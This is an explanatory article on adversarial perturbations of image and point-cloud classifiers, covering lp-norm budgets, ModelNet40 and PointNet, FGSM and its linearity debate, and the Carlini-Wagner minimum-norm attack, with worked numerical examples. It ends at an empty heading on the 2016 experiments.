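# FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and PGD perturbations of images, and why their lp-norm limits do not keep changes to 3D shapes invisible

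## What an adversarial perturbation is, in an image and in a point cloud

An adversarial perturbation is a small, calculated change to an input that makes a machine-learning model misclassify it. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph, and the model classifies the changed version differently even though it looks the same to a person. From 2018, researchers also attacked models that recognise 3D shapes, which a computer often stores as a point cloud, a set of points in space.

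*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the idea to attacks on spam filters in 2004 and to a theoretical paper of 1988. The name came later, from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, classified correctly, and used an optimisation procedure to look for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. In one set of altered photographs, AlexNet labelled every picture "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the typical change to a pixel was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

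The calculation matters because random noise of the same size has almost no effect. On a set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations with an average size of 0.058 that reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused that network no errors. When they added noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, a classifier still got 51% of them right.

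Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found no consistent definition of "adversarial example" in the literature and defined it broadly as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Most work on the standard image attacks (the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack, and projected gradient descent or PGD) uses a narrower definition, a correctly classified input plus a perturbation of limited size.

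### Logits, loss and gradient

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network does this by computing a score for each class, called a logit, and then applying softmax, a function that turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. People read these numbers as probabilities, and the network returns the class with the largest one. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ostrich, and a photograph of a cat gets logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network returns "cat".

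The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.41. If a change to the photograph moves the logits to 1.2, 1.7 and 0, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.34, the loss rises to 1.08, and the network's answer changes to "dog".

To find such a change, an attacker needs to know which way to push each pixel. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input holds exactly that information. It has one entry per input number, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises or falls when that number alone increases slightly. As Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, note, the standard algorithm for training networks, backpropagation, also computes this gradient efficiently. The lecture notes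 by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, put attack and training next to each other. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the network's internal weights θ to make the loss small. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input x, whose correct label is y:

maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ in an allowed set.

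Everything in the rest of the subject that concerns visibility is about the choice of that allowed set.

Computing the gradient directly requires the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights and the rest of the model's design has white-box access. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) defend assuming this access because an attacker without it can query the model, train a substitute that imitates it, and use adversarial examples made for the substitute against the original.

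An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label. To make a model label a cat as an ostrich, for example, a targeted attack can lower the loss for "ostrich" instead of raising the loss for "cat". Targeted attacks are harder, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those of untargeted attacks. The difficulty also depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one.

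### The size of a change

The usual allowed set contains every perturbation whose lp-norm is at most some budget ε. For a perturbation v with entries v₁ to vₙ, the general formula is

‖v‖p = (|v₁|^p + … + |vₙ|^p)^(1/p).

When p = 2, the lp norm is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and in the limit the l∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single entry. The l0 norm counts the nonzero entries. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change does not double the count, but it is commonly called one. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel whose red and blue values both change counts once.

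Take a grey image of four pixels and the change (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). Two entries are non-zero, so l0 is 2. The squares are 0.09 and 0.16, which add up to 0.25, so l2 is 0.5. The largest change in either direction is 0.4, and that is l∞. It helps to set this beside a change that brightens every pixel a little:

| Change | l0 | l2 | l∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
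| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two changes have the same l2 norm. An l∞ limit of 0.3 would allow only the even change, while an l0 limit of 2 would allow only the concentrated one.

For a given typical change per entry, the l2 norm grows with the number of entries. The digit images of Szegedy and colleagues have 784 pixels, so their typical change of 0.058 per pixel amounts to an l2 norm of about 1.6, more than the largest possible change to any one pixel. An l2 budget therefore makes sense only for inputs of a stated size. No lp-norm depends on where the changes fall, so shuffling the entries of a perturbation among the pixels leaves all three values the same, whether the changes end up in a patch of clear sky or in the fur of a cat.

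Researchers use these norms because they are simple to compute and because changes with a small norm are often invisible in photographs. Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for all three norms, called them reasonable approximations of human perception but said that no distance measure matches it perfectly. They left the search for a better measure to others.

### A grid of pixels and a set of points

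An image is a fixed grid of pixels. A grey picture of height h and width w is a list of h × w brightness values between 0 and 1, and a colour picture has three times as many values. Each value's place in the list determines its location on the grid. An attacker can change the brightness at a location but cannot move the location, add a pixel or push a value beyond black or white. The usual 8-bit format also limits how small a change can be, because it stores values in steps of 1/255.

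A point cloud is an unordered set of points, each with x, y and z coordinates, that represents the surface of an object. Depth cameras and lidar (laser scanners like those on self-driving cars) produce point clouds. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, explain why image attacks are hard to adapt to this kind of data. A point cloud has no regular structure of values to adjust, the number of points can vary from one cloud to the next, and an attacker can add new points anywhere in space.

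Point coordinates have no natural limits. An attack can brighten a pixel only until it is white, but it can move a point any distance. Changing a coordinate also moves part of the surface itself, rather than altering the shade of a spot as a changed pixel value does. If the cloud carries no colour, an attack can perturb only its geometry.

Because the points in a cloud have no fixed order, an lp-norm can measure a change only if each changed point is paired with the original point it came from. Without that pairing, subtracting two files entry by entry gives a large difference when they list the same points in different orders, even though the shape is identical. An attack that only shifts existing points keeps the pairing, but one that adds points loses it and needs a measure that compares whole sets.

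### ModelNet40 and PointNet

Much of the research on recognising point clouds, and on attacking the models that do it, uses ModelNet40, a benchmark of 12,311 computer-aided design (CAD) models in 40 classes of man-made things such as chairs, airplanes and vases. Wu, Song and colleagues (2014), in *3D ShapeNets*, downloaded the CAD models from online libraries, paid crowd workers to confirm that each shape matched its category, and then inspected the shapes by hand to remove stray objects. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, used 9,843 of the shapes for training and 2,468 for testing. They sampled 1,024 points evenly from the surface of each shape and scaled them to fit inside a ball of radius 1. Each input is therefore 3,072 numbers, three coordinates for each point.

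The scaling discards real size, so the same budget allows different physical shifts on different objects. A shift of 0.01 is about 20 centimetres on an airliner 40 metres long and about half a millimetre on a ten-centimetre cup. *Enhancing 3D Point Cloud Classification with ModelNet-R and Point-SkipNet* (Saeid, Salarpour and MohajerAnsari, 2025) lists this loss of scale among the dataset's flaws, along with wrong labels and almost flat objects. The clouds are also much cleaner than real data. *ModelNet40-E* (2025) contrasts their clear, uniform sampling with the noise, gaps and hidden surfaces of actual scans. A misplaced point probably stands out more on a clean cloud than among the stray points of a real one.

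PointNet, which Qi and colleagues introduced, was the first network to classify raw point clouds directly. The points in a cloud have no order, so PointNet is designed to give the same answer for all N! orderings of N points. It runs each point separately through the same small network, which converts the three coordinates into a longer list of numbers called features, 1,024 of them in the usual version. Max pooling then keeps the largest value of each feature across all the points. The final layers compute the logits from this single list of 1,024 maxima.

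Suppose, for example, that a point cloud has three points with two features each, and their values are (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). Max pooling keeps the largest value of each feature, 0.7 and 0.9. The third point supplies neither, so deleting it leaves the output unchanged.

Qi and colleagues call the points that supply the maxima the critical points. They proved that the answer cannot change as long as all critical points stay in place and every other point lies within a certain outer region, which they computed and drew for sample shapes. In their pictures, the critical points trace something like the object's skeleton. There are at most as many critical points as features. *Learning to Sample* (2018) counted an average of 429 among the 1,024 points of a ModelNet40 test shape, about 42%, for a basic version of PointNet, although critical points are often described as a handful.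 The remaining points contribute nothing, but any of them can become critical if it moves to where one of its features exceeds the current maximum.

This makes the network very tolerant of accidental damage. When Qi and colleagues removed half the points, accuracy fell by only 2.4% or 3.8%, depending on how they chose which points to keep. But the theorem applies only when the critical points are left alone, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who looks for them. Xiang and colleagues, who attacked PointNet, pointed out that its designers had not studied deliberate manipulation. PointNet is also an old network, and it classifies 89.2% of ModelNet40 test shapes correctly, while *MS-Point* (2026) reaches 94.3% and the best systems in *A Survey on Deep Learning Architectures for Point Cloud Classification and Segmentation* (2026) exceed 96%.

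### Three senses of "imperceptible"

Papers on adversarial perturbations regularly call them imperceptible, but the word can mean at least three different claims. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker has to achieve, and their categories can be used to name these claims.

A perturbation is indistinguishable if a person who has the original and the changed input side by side cannot tell them apart. An input is non-suspicious if a person who sees it alone takes it for an ordinary, untampered one. It is label-preserving if a person still puts it in the same class as before, however obvious the tampering. (The corresponding category in Gilmer and colleagues, content preservation, is stricter: a picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person. For a classification benchmark a chair need only remain some chair.)

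An indistinguishable change to an ordinary-looking input is also non-suspicious and label-preserving, but neither of these two weaker properties implies the other. A chair with a spike sticking out of its seat is still clearly a chair, but it looks suspicious. A vase that an attacker has smoothly reshaped into a bowl looks untouched, but it is no longer a vase. A test that asks people to name the object therefore won't detect the spike, and one that asks them to look for signs of tampering won't detect the reshaping.

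The property an attacker needs depends on the situation. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match and have to get past an automatic copyright filter. Their viewers will accept odd cropping or a wide border as long as they can follow the fight, so the streamers have no reason to hide the change. A recording meant to give secret orders to a voice assistant has to sound innocent to people in the room, but they have no original to compare it with. Real attackers seem to think along these lines. Vassilev and colleagues recount an analysis of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 cases that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

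Label preservation also requires a clear original label, and some labels in ModelNet40 were unclear. When Saeid and colleagues re-examined the 169 objects in the class "flower pot", they moved 72 to "vase". If an attack makes a model call one of those 72 a vase, the published statistics count it as a success, although that answer is arguably correct.

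## The fast gradient sign method and its single step

Szegedy and colleagues' optimisation procedure had to run a new search for every image. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this search with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss once per image and then changes every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient entry.

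### Deriving the step

The attacker wants the perturbation δ that raises the loss most while no entry of δ exceeds ε in size. Solving this exactly is impractical for a large network, so FGSM solves an easier problem. Close to the input x, a smooth function is nearly equal to its linear approximation. If g is the gradient of the loss at x, then

loss(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ loss(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

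The attacker cannot influence the first term, the loss on the original image, so only the sum matters. An l∞ limit applies to each entry separately, which means that the attacker can maximise each product gᵢδᵢ without regard to the others. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way, the product equals ε|gᵢ|. For all entries together, the answer is

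δ = ε · sign(g),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. The sizes of the gradient entries have dropped out of the perturbation. A pixel that hardly affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly, because changing one more pixel by ε does not increase the l∞ norm.

Under an l2 limit, the pixels share one allowance, since the squares of all the changes together may not exceed ε². For a given length, the sum is largest when δ points in the same direction as g (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the best step is the gradient itself, scaled to length ε:

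δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂.

Suppose the gradient of the loss over four pixels is (0.6, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1). With ε = 0.1, the sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which has an l2 norm of 0.2 and a predicted rise in loss of 0.10. An l2 step of the same length is about (0.19, −0.06, 0.03, −0.03). Its predicted rise is larger, at 0.13, but it changes the first pixel almost twice as much.

Papers sometimes don't make clear which version of FGSM they mean. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) omits from its FGSM formula the sign function that gives the method its name. The library it documents, a free collection of attack software, can clip the result so that no pixel is darker than black or brighter than white. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the desired wrong class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

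### Many small changes, one large sum

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes can matter. The model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Adding the perturbation ε · sign(w) to the inputs, where w is the vector of weights, shifts the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The shift grows with n, while the perturbation's l∞ norm stays at ε.

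A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, each value contributes an average of 0.00007 to the FGSM shift in the score, for a total of about 10.5. If the score is the difference between two logits, this changes the ratio of the two class probabilities by a factor of more than 30,000. When the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift grows with the square root of the number of values. For weights of roughly equal size, it is 0.007 × 0.01 × 388, or about 0.03. Both perturbations have the same l∞ and l2 norms, despite their different effects on the score. On a digit image with 784 pixels, the same weights and ε give a shift of about 0.055 for FGSM and 0.002 for random signs.

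In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) found this argument unconvincing because it leaves out the score of the original image, which can also grow with the number of inputs. Suppose pixels typically differ from mid-grey by 0.3. If these differences are unrelated to the signs of the weights, the original image's score is typically about 1, and a shift of 10.5 is much larger. If they match the signs perfectly, the score is about 450, and the same shift is negligible.

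Tanay and Griffin tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s, enlarged from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the test digits took perturbations with an l2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The classifier was therefore no easier to fool with fifty times as many inputs. The objection seems right for extra pixels that mostly repeat the information in their neighbours. The sum still explains why a calculated perturbation has a much larger effect than random noise of the same size, but it doesn't predict how small a successful perturbation can be.

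### The panda and the benchmark results

In the best-known FGSM example, Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda, using ε = 0.007, to fool GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from 2014. The network classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture.

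Goodfellow and colleagues measured error rates on two benchmarks of small images, MNIST (grey handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes). They attacked a softmax classifier, which computes its logits in a single linear layer, and two maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
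| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax, one layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The maxout networks were wrong slightly less often than the softmax classifier, but their wrong answers had much higher confidence, so a system that rejects only low-confidence answers would have accepted most of these errors.

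The values of ε are on different scales. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the way from black to white, or about 64 brightness steps. Goodfellow and colleagues rescaled the CIFAR-10 pixel values to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation. Both changes are much larger than the change to the panda.

### Why the change should be invisible

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the change to be invisible because an 8-bit file discards any difference smaller than one brightness step. They argued that a classifier should treat the original and perturbed inputs the same if every entry of the perturbation is smaller than that step. They chose the l∞ norm for the same reason. For the panda, they set ε to the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, on the scale GoogLeNet uses for its inputs.

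*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) goes further and calls the panda perturbation imperceptible because an 8-bit PNG file cannot store it. This does not quite fit the other account, in which the perturbation is one whole brightness step and would survive saving. On either account, a screen would show the same picture or one that differs by a single step per value, which is a good reason to expect the two pandas to look the same. This is an inference from a file format, and it covers only perturbations of about that size.

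Goodfellow and colleagues needed a different argument for MNIST. Each pixel in these images is essentially ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate a change of 0.25 in either direction, and they noted that people read the altered digits without difficulty. Their argument is that the digit keeps its label, although the change is easy to see. Tanay and Griffin call the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST "very perceptible". Papernot and colleagues note that a larger ε makes misclassification more likely but also makes the perturbation easier for a person to detect.

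FGSM also changes every pixel value by the full ε, unless a gradient entry is exactly zero. With no zero entries, the l2 norm of the change is ε√n, where n is the number of pixel values, and this is the most that the l∞ limit permits. For a 224 × 224 colour image and ε = 0.007, it is about 2.7. On a point cloud, the same rule would shift every coordinate by ε, whatever the surface looks like there. Tanay and Griffin objected that a change of ε to one corner pixel has the same l∞ norm as a change of ε to the entire image, although people would not see the two as equally large. They used the l2 step instead, but thought the choice made little practical difference beyond the direction of the step.

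### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples fool deep networks because the networks are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected the opposite, that the cause was extreme non-linearity, and pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, like the rational numbers among the reals. As evidence, Goodfellow's team first noted that FGSM fools deep networks even though its step is optimal only for a linear function. They also pointed out that designers prefer units such as the ReLU because such units make training easier. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of ReLUs consists of linear pieces.

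When Goodfellow and colleagues moved one digit along the FGSM direction by varying ε, the logits of a maxout network changed almost linearly. The network gave wrong answers over long, unbroken ranges of ε, so the errors seem to occupy broad regions rather than tiny pockets. A much less linear network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored example, still misclassified 55.4% of FGSM digits at ε = 0.25, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. Among digits that both a maxout network and a one-layer softmax classifier got wrong, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, as one would expect if the deeper network resembled a linear classifier.

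Mathematicians later proved a version of the claim for networks with random weights, as they are before training. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) considered inputs of length √n, where n is the number of input values. In their setting, the network's output and gradient are both about 1 in size, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √n. A step whose length does not grow with n is therefore enough to flip the sign of the output. With 150,528 input values, the input has a length of 388 and the step is at most a few units long, depending on how certain the attacker wants to be of success. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) removed the upper limit on the network's width, covered deeper networks too,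 and needed the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient. Both proofs use the plain gradient step instead of the sign step.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a way to find every point on a straight line at which a network passes from one linear piece to the next. They applied it to trained networks, along the line from an image to its misclassified FGSM version. The line crossed many pieces, whereas both ends would lie in the same piece if the linear explanation held strictly. It also usually crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction. For normally trained networks, the median ratio of pieces in the FGSM direction to pieces in the random one was 1.36. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so in about a quarter of cases the FGSM direction had no more pieces than the random one.

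Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that this test is stricter than necessary, because a linear approximation can still be good when a line crosses many pieces with almost the same slope. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line and found an average error above 250%. This result is more damaging to the linear explanation, although a few very large errors can dominate such an average. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same distance. If linearity alone made networks vulnerable, the resistant ones should be less linear. Small input changes barely affect the output of a linear function with a gentle slope, so the slope must matter at least as much as the linearity.

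Tanay and Griffin had made a similar point with an artificial example. They created images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and look at the right half. To change its answer, an attacker following the gradient has to turn the right half from black to white, and a person would then agree with the new answer, so the classifier has no adversarial examples even though it is linear. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes a distinction that fits both results, which is that linearity lets gradient attacks work, but vulnerability depends on which directions the network is sensitive to.

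The strict form of the linear explanation is therefore wrong for the trained networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured. If the loss were linear within the budget, one step would be the best possible attack, and repeating it in smaller steps, as PGD does, would not improve it. A looser claim still holds, which is that the loss often keeps rising far enough along the initial direction for one step to succeed.

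There is still no accepted replacement. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on the basic mechanism. They propose that networks are vulnerable because they pack more features into their internal representations than these have dimensions, which makes the features interfere with each other. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they estimated that the set of inputs it confidently assigns to one class extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for natural images of that class. Because every class has such a large set, any image lies close to all of these sets.

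### Single-step attacks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use FGSM mainly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. They use it most in adversarial training, which includes perturbed images in a network's training so that it learns to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced adversarial training with FGSM and reduced a maxout network's error on FGSM-perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random changes of ±ε left the error at 86.2%, as expected, since random changes tend to cancel when the network sums their effects.

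Training on PGD examples protects a network better than training on FGSM examples but takes much longer. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty faster methods, most of them refinements of single-step training, using the same networks and settings. On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network with averaged weights classified 50.5% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, after 117 minutes of training. A single-step method called NuAT, which also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images, reached 50.1% after 49 minutes. Plain FGSM training took 33 minutes but reached only 37.3%.

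Single-step training can also fail suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network on FGSM examples and tested it after each pass through the training images. Between one pass and the next, its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, while it continued to resist FGSM. By saving the network more often, Pan found that the collapse took only 75 batches of images. In a related measurement, the direction of the single-step attack went from closely matching the PGD direction to being perpendicular to it (the cosine between them fell from 0.82 to 0.00). The network was still easy to fool, but its gradient no longer pointed toward the changes that would fool it, a condition known as gradient masking.

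Here the linear approximation behind FGSM fails completely. Under that approximation, the step should always raise the loss, but *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some single-step examples lower it, and that a few of these appear before the collapse. Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that does best against PGD on a separate set of images, which is probably why plain FGSM training scores 37.3% in their benchmark rather than close to zero. Pan's remedy is to reset the network's weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD drops. With this reset, a single-step method reached 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and did not collapse in any of four runs.

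Researchers also use FGSM as a measuring tool. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses it to test how linear a network is around an image, by tracking the logit of the correct class as ε grows. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) runs it alongside PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, with ε from 0 to 0.4 on MNIST and from 0 to 0.067 on CIFAR-10, to show how accuracy falls as ε grows.

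Relying on FGSM alone is riskier. As Salvatore and colleagues explain, any attack gives only an upper limit on a network's accuracy under the worst perturbation, because a stronger attack may succeed where a weaker one failed. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) asked AI agents to audit models that predict breast cancer or death in intensive care, with FGSM as the main gradient-based test. Eniolade describes resistance to FGSM as "one attack surface, not the complete picture", and the audit includes a second attack that needs no gradients. But the most heavily defended models in the audit had trained on FGSM perturbations, so a good FGSM score could simply mean that they had learned to resist FGSM.

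## The Carlini-Wagner search for the smallest change

FGSM starts from a budget ε and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it. The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. It requires the network to return a chosen wrong class and looks for the smallest perturbation that achieves this. For an image x and a target class t, the problem is:

minimise the norm of δ, provided that the network labels x + δ as t and every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1.

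Szegedy and colleagues had already posed the problem this way in 2013. Carlini and Wagner compared many ways of solving it and built their attack from the ones that worked best.

Researchers call such attacks minimum-norm attacks. A fixed-budget attack like FGSM shows only whether it succeeded within ε, while a minimum-norm attack gives the size of the smallest successful change it found for each image. These sizes give the network's accuracy at every budget. If they are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for three images, the network gets two of the three right at a budget of 0.3 and one at 0.6. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks by accuracy under l2 attack, and 17 of them moved by at least five places as ε varied, so results at a single budget can mislead. As with any attack, the sizes are only upper limits, because a smaller change that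 the attack missed may also succeed.

### The margin loss

A gradient-based search cannot work directly with the condition on the label, because the label does not change gradually. It stays "cat" until it suddenly becomes "dog". Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the condition with a function f that is zero or less when the network returns the target class and positive when it returns another. The l2 attack minimises

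‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where the constant c > 0 sets how much a failure to reach the target costs relative to the size of the change. Their choice of f, now usually called the margin loss, compares logits:

f(x′) = max(largest logit of any other class − logit of t, −κ).

The photograph from the first section has logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ostrich". If the target is "dog", the largest other logit is 2, so f is 2 − 1 = 1. If a perturbation moves the logits to 1.2, 1.7 and 0, the difference becomes 1.2 − 1.7 = −0.5. With κ = 0, f is then 0, its minimum. The search can then reduce only the size of δ, so it moves back towards the original image until "dog" is barely ahead.

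The confidence parameter κ sets how far ahead the target has to be before f stops falling. With κ = 1, f would be −0.5 in this example, and the search could still lower it by widening the lead to 1. A larger κ produces a more confident error but needs a larger change.

Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of f on MNIST. With random target classes, attacks using the margin between logits always succeeded, while attacks using the same margin between softmax probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. Attacks using cross-entropy, the loss in earlier attacks, also always succeeded, but their average distortion was about a quarter higher than that of the logit margin attacks.

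Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to softmax, which flattens the probabilities. Near the original image, a small change hardly affects the probability of the target class. They measured an average slope of about one millionth there, compared with one half at the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, when the search stops limiting the size of the change. The target's logit rises almost linearly between the two images, so a loss based on the logit can use one value of c throughout.

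### Keeping pixels in range

Carlini and Wagner kept the pixels in range by optimising a new variable w instead of the perturbation. Each pixel of the altered image is

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

Tanh maps any number to one between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays between 0 and 1 for any w. A w of 0 gives 0.5 (mid-grey), 1 gives 0.88 and 3 gives 0.998.

An alternative to the tanh substitution is to clip the pixels after every step, but this interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the loss avoids that problem, but a pixel that has gone far out of range then no longer affects the loss and can get stuck there. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the choice mattered less than these problems suggest. With the margin loss, all three methods always succeeded, and clipping after every step gave slightly smaller changes on average than tanh.

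Carlini and Wagner used Adam for the optimisation, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Ordinary gradient descent found equally good solutions but took much longer. Any such search can settle on a change that is the smallest only among similar changes, so they also ran it from several random starting points near the original image.

Finally, the attack rounds each pixel to a whole brightness step. The perturbations are so small that rounding can make the network classify the image correctly again. When that happened, Carlini and Wagner changed one pixel at a time by one step until the network was wrong again, and this repair never failed.

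### The search over c

Suppose that in the most effective direction, each unit of l2 length reduces the margin between "cat" and "dog" by 2. The original margin is 1, so the smallest successful change has a length of 0.5. For a shorter change of length s, the attack minimises

s² + c(1 − 2s),

which is lowest at s = c. If c is below 0.5, the search stops too early and the label is still "cat". If c is 0.5 or more, the search continues to a length of 0.5, where "dog" draws level, and the slightest further step changes the label.

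The attacker doesn't know this threshold in advance. Carlini's code for the attack, *l2_attack.py* (2016), starts with c = 0.001 and multiplies it by 10 after every failure. After the first success, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that worked. In the example, 0.001 and 0.01 fail, and the next four rounds go as follows:

| Round | c | Length of the change | Remaining margin | Result |
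| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | failure |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | success |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0 | success |
| 6 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.35 | failure |

By the ninth and last round, c is 0.52. Each round takes up to 10,000 steps, so an attack on one image can take 90,000 steps, while FGSM takes one. The code keeps the smallest successful change found at any step of any round.

In this example, every c above 0.5 leads to the same change. On a real network, a large c makes the first steps follow whatever direction lowers f fastest, and the search ends further from the original. When Carlini and Wagner varied c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the changes were larger. The smallest c that worked gave a change within 5% of the best one in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

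### The l0 and l∞ versions

Gradient descent cannot minimise the l0 norm, because a count of changed pixels has no useful slope. Reducing a pixel's change from 0.3 to 0.2, for example, leaves the count the same. Carlini and Wagner instead used their l2 attack to eliminate pixels one at a time. They ran it on the whole image, found the pixel whose change contributed least to lowering f, and permanently reset that pixel to its original value. They then reran the attack on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution to save time, and repeated the process until the attack failed. They measured each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by its gradient entry. Choosing the pixel with the smallest change to reset left 1.5 times as many altered pixels at the end.

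The l∞ norm does have a slope, but only for the largest entry. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The norm penalises only the 0.50, so the next step may bring them to 0.48 and 0.51, and the one after that may swap them back. To stop this, they replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + the sum over all pixels of max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

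The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the search finds a solution with every change below τ, it lowers τ by 10% and starts again from that solution. It ends when it can no longer get every change below τ. Reaching 0.013, a typical result on CIFAR-10, takes about 41 reductions.

### The 2016 experiments

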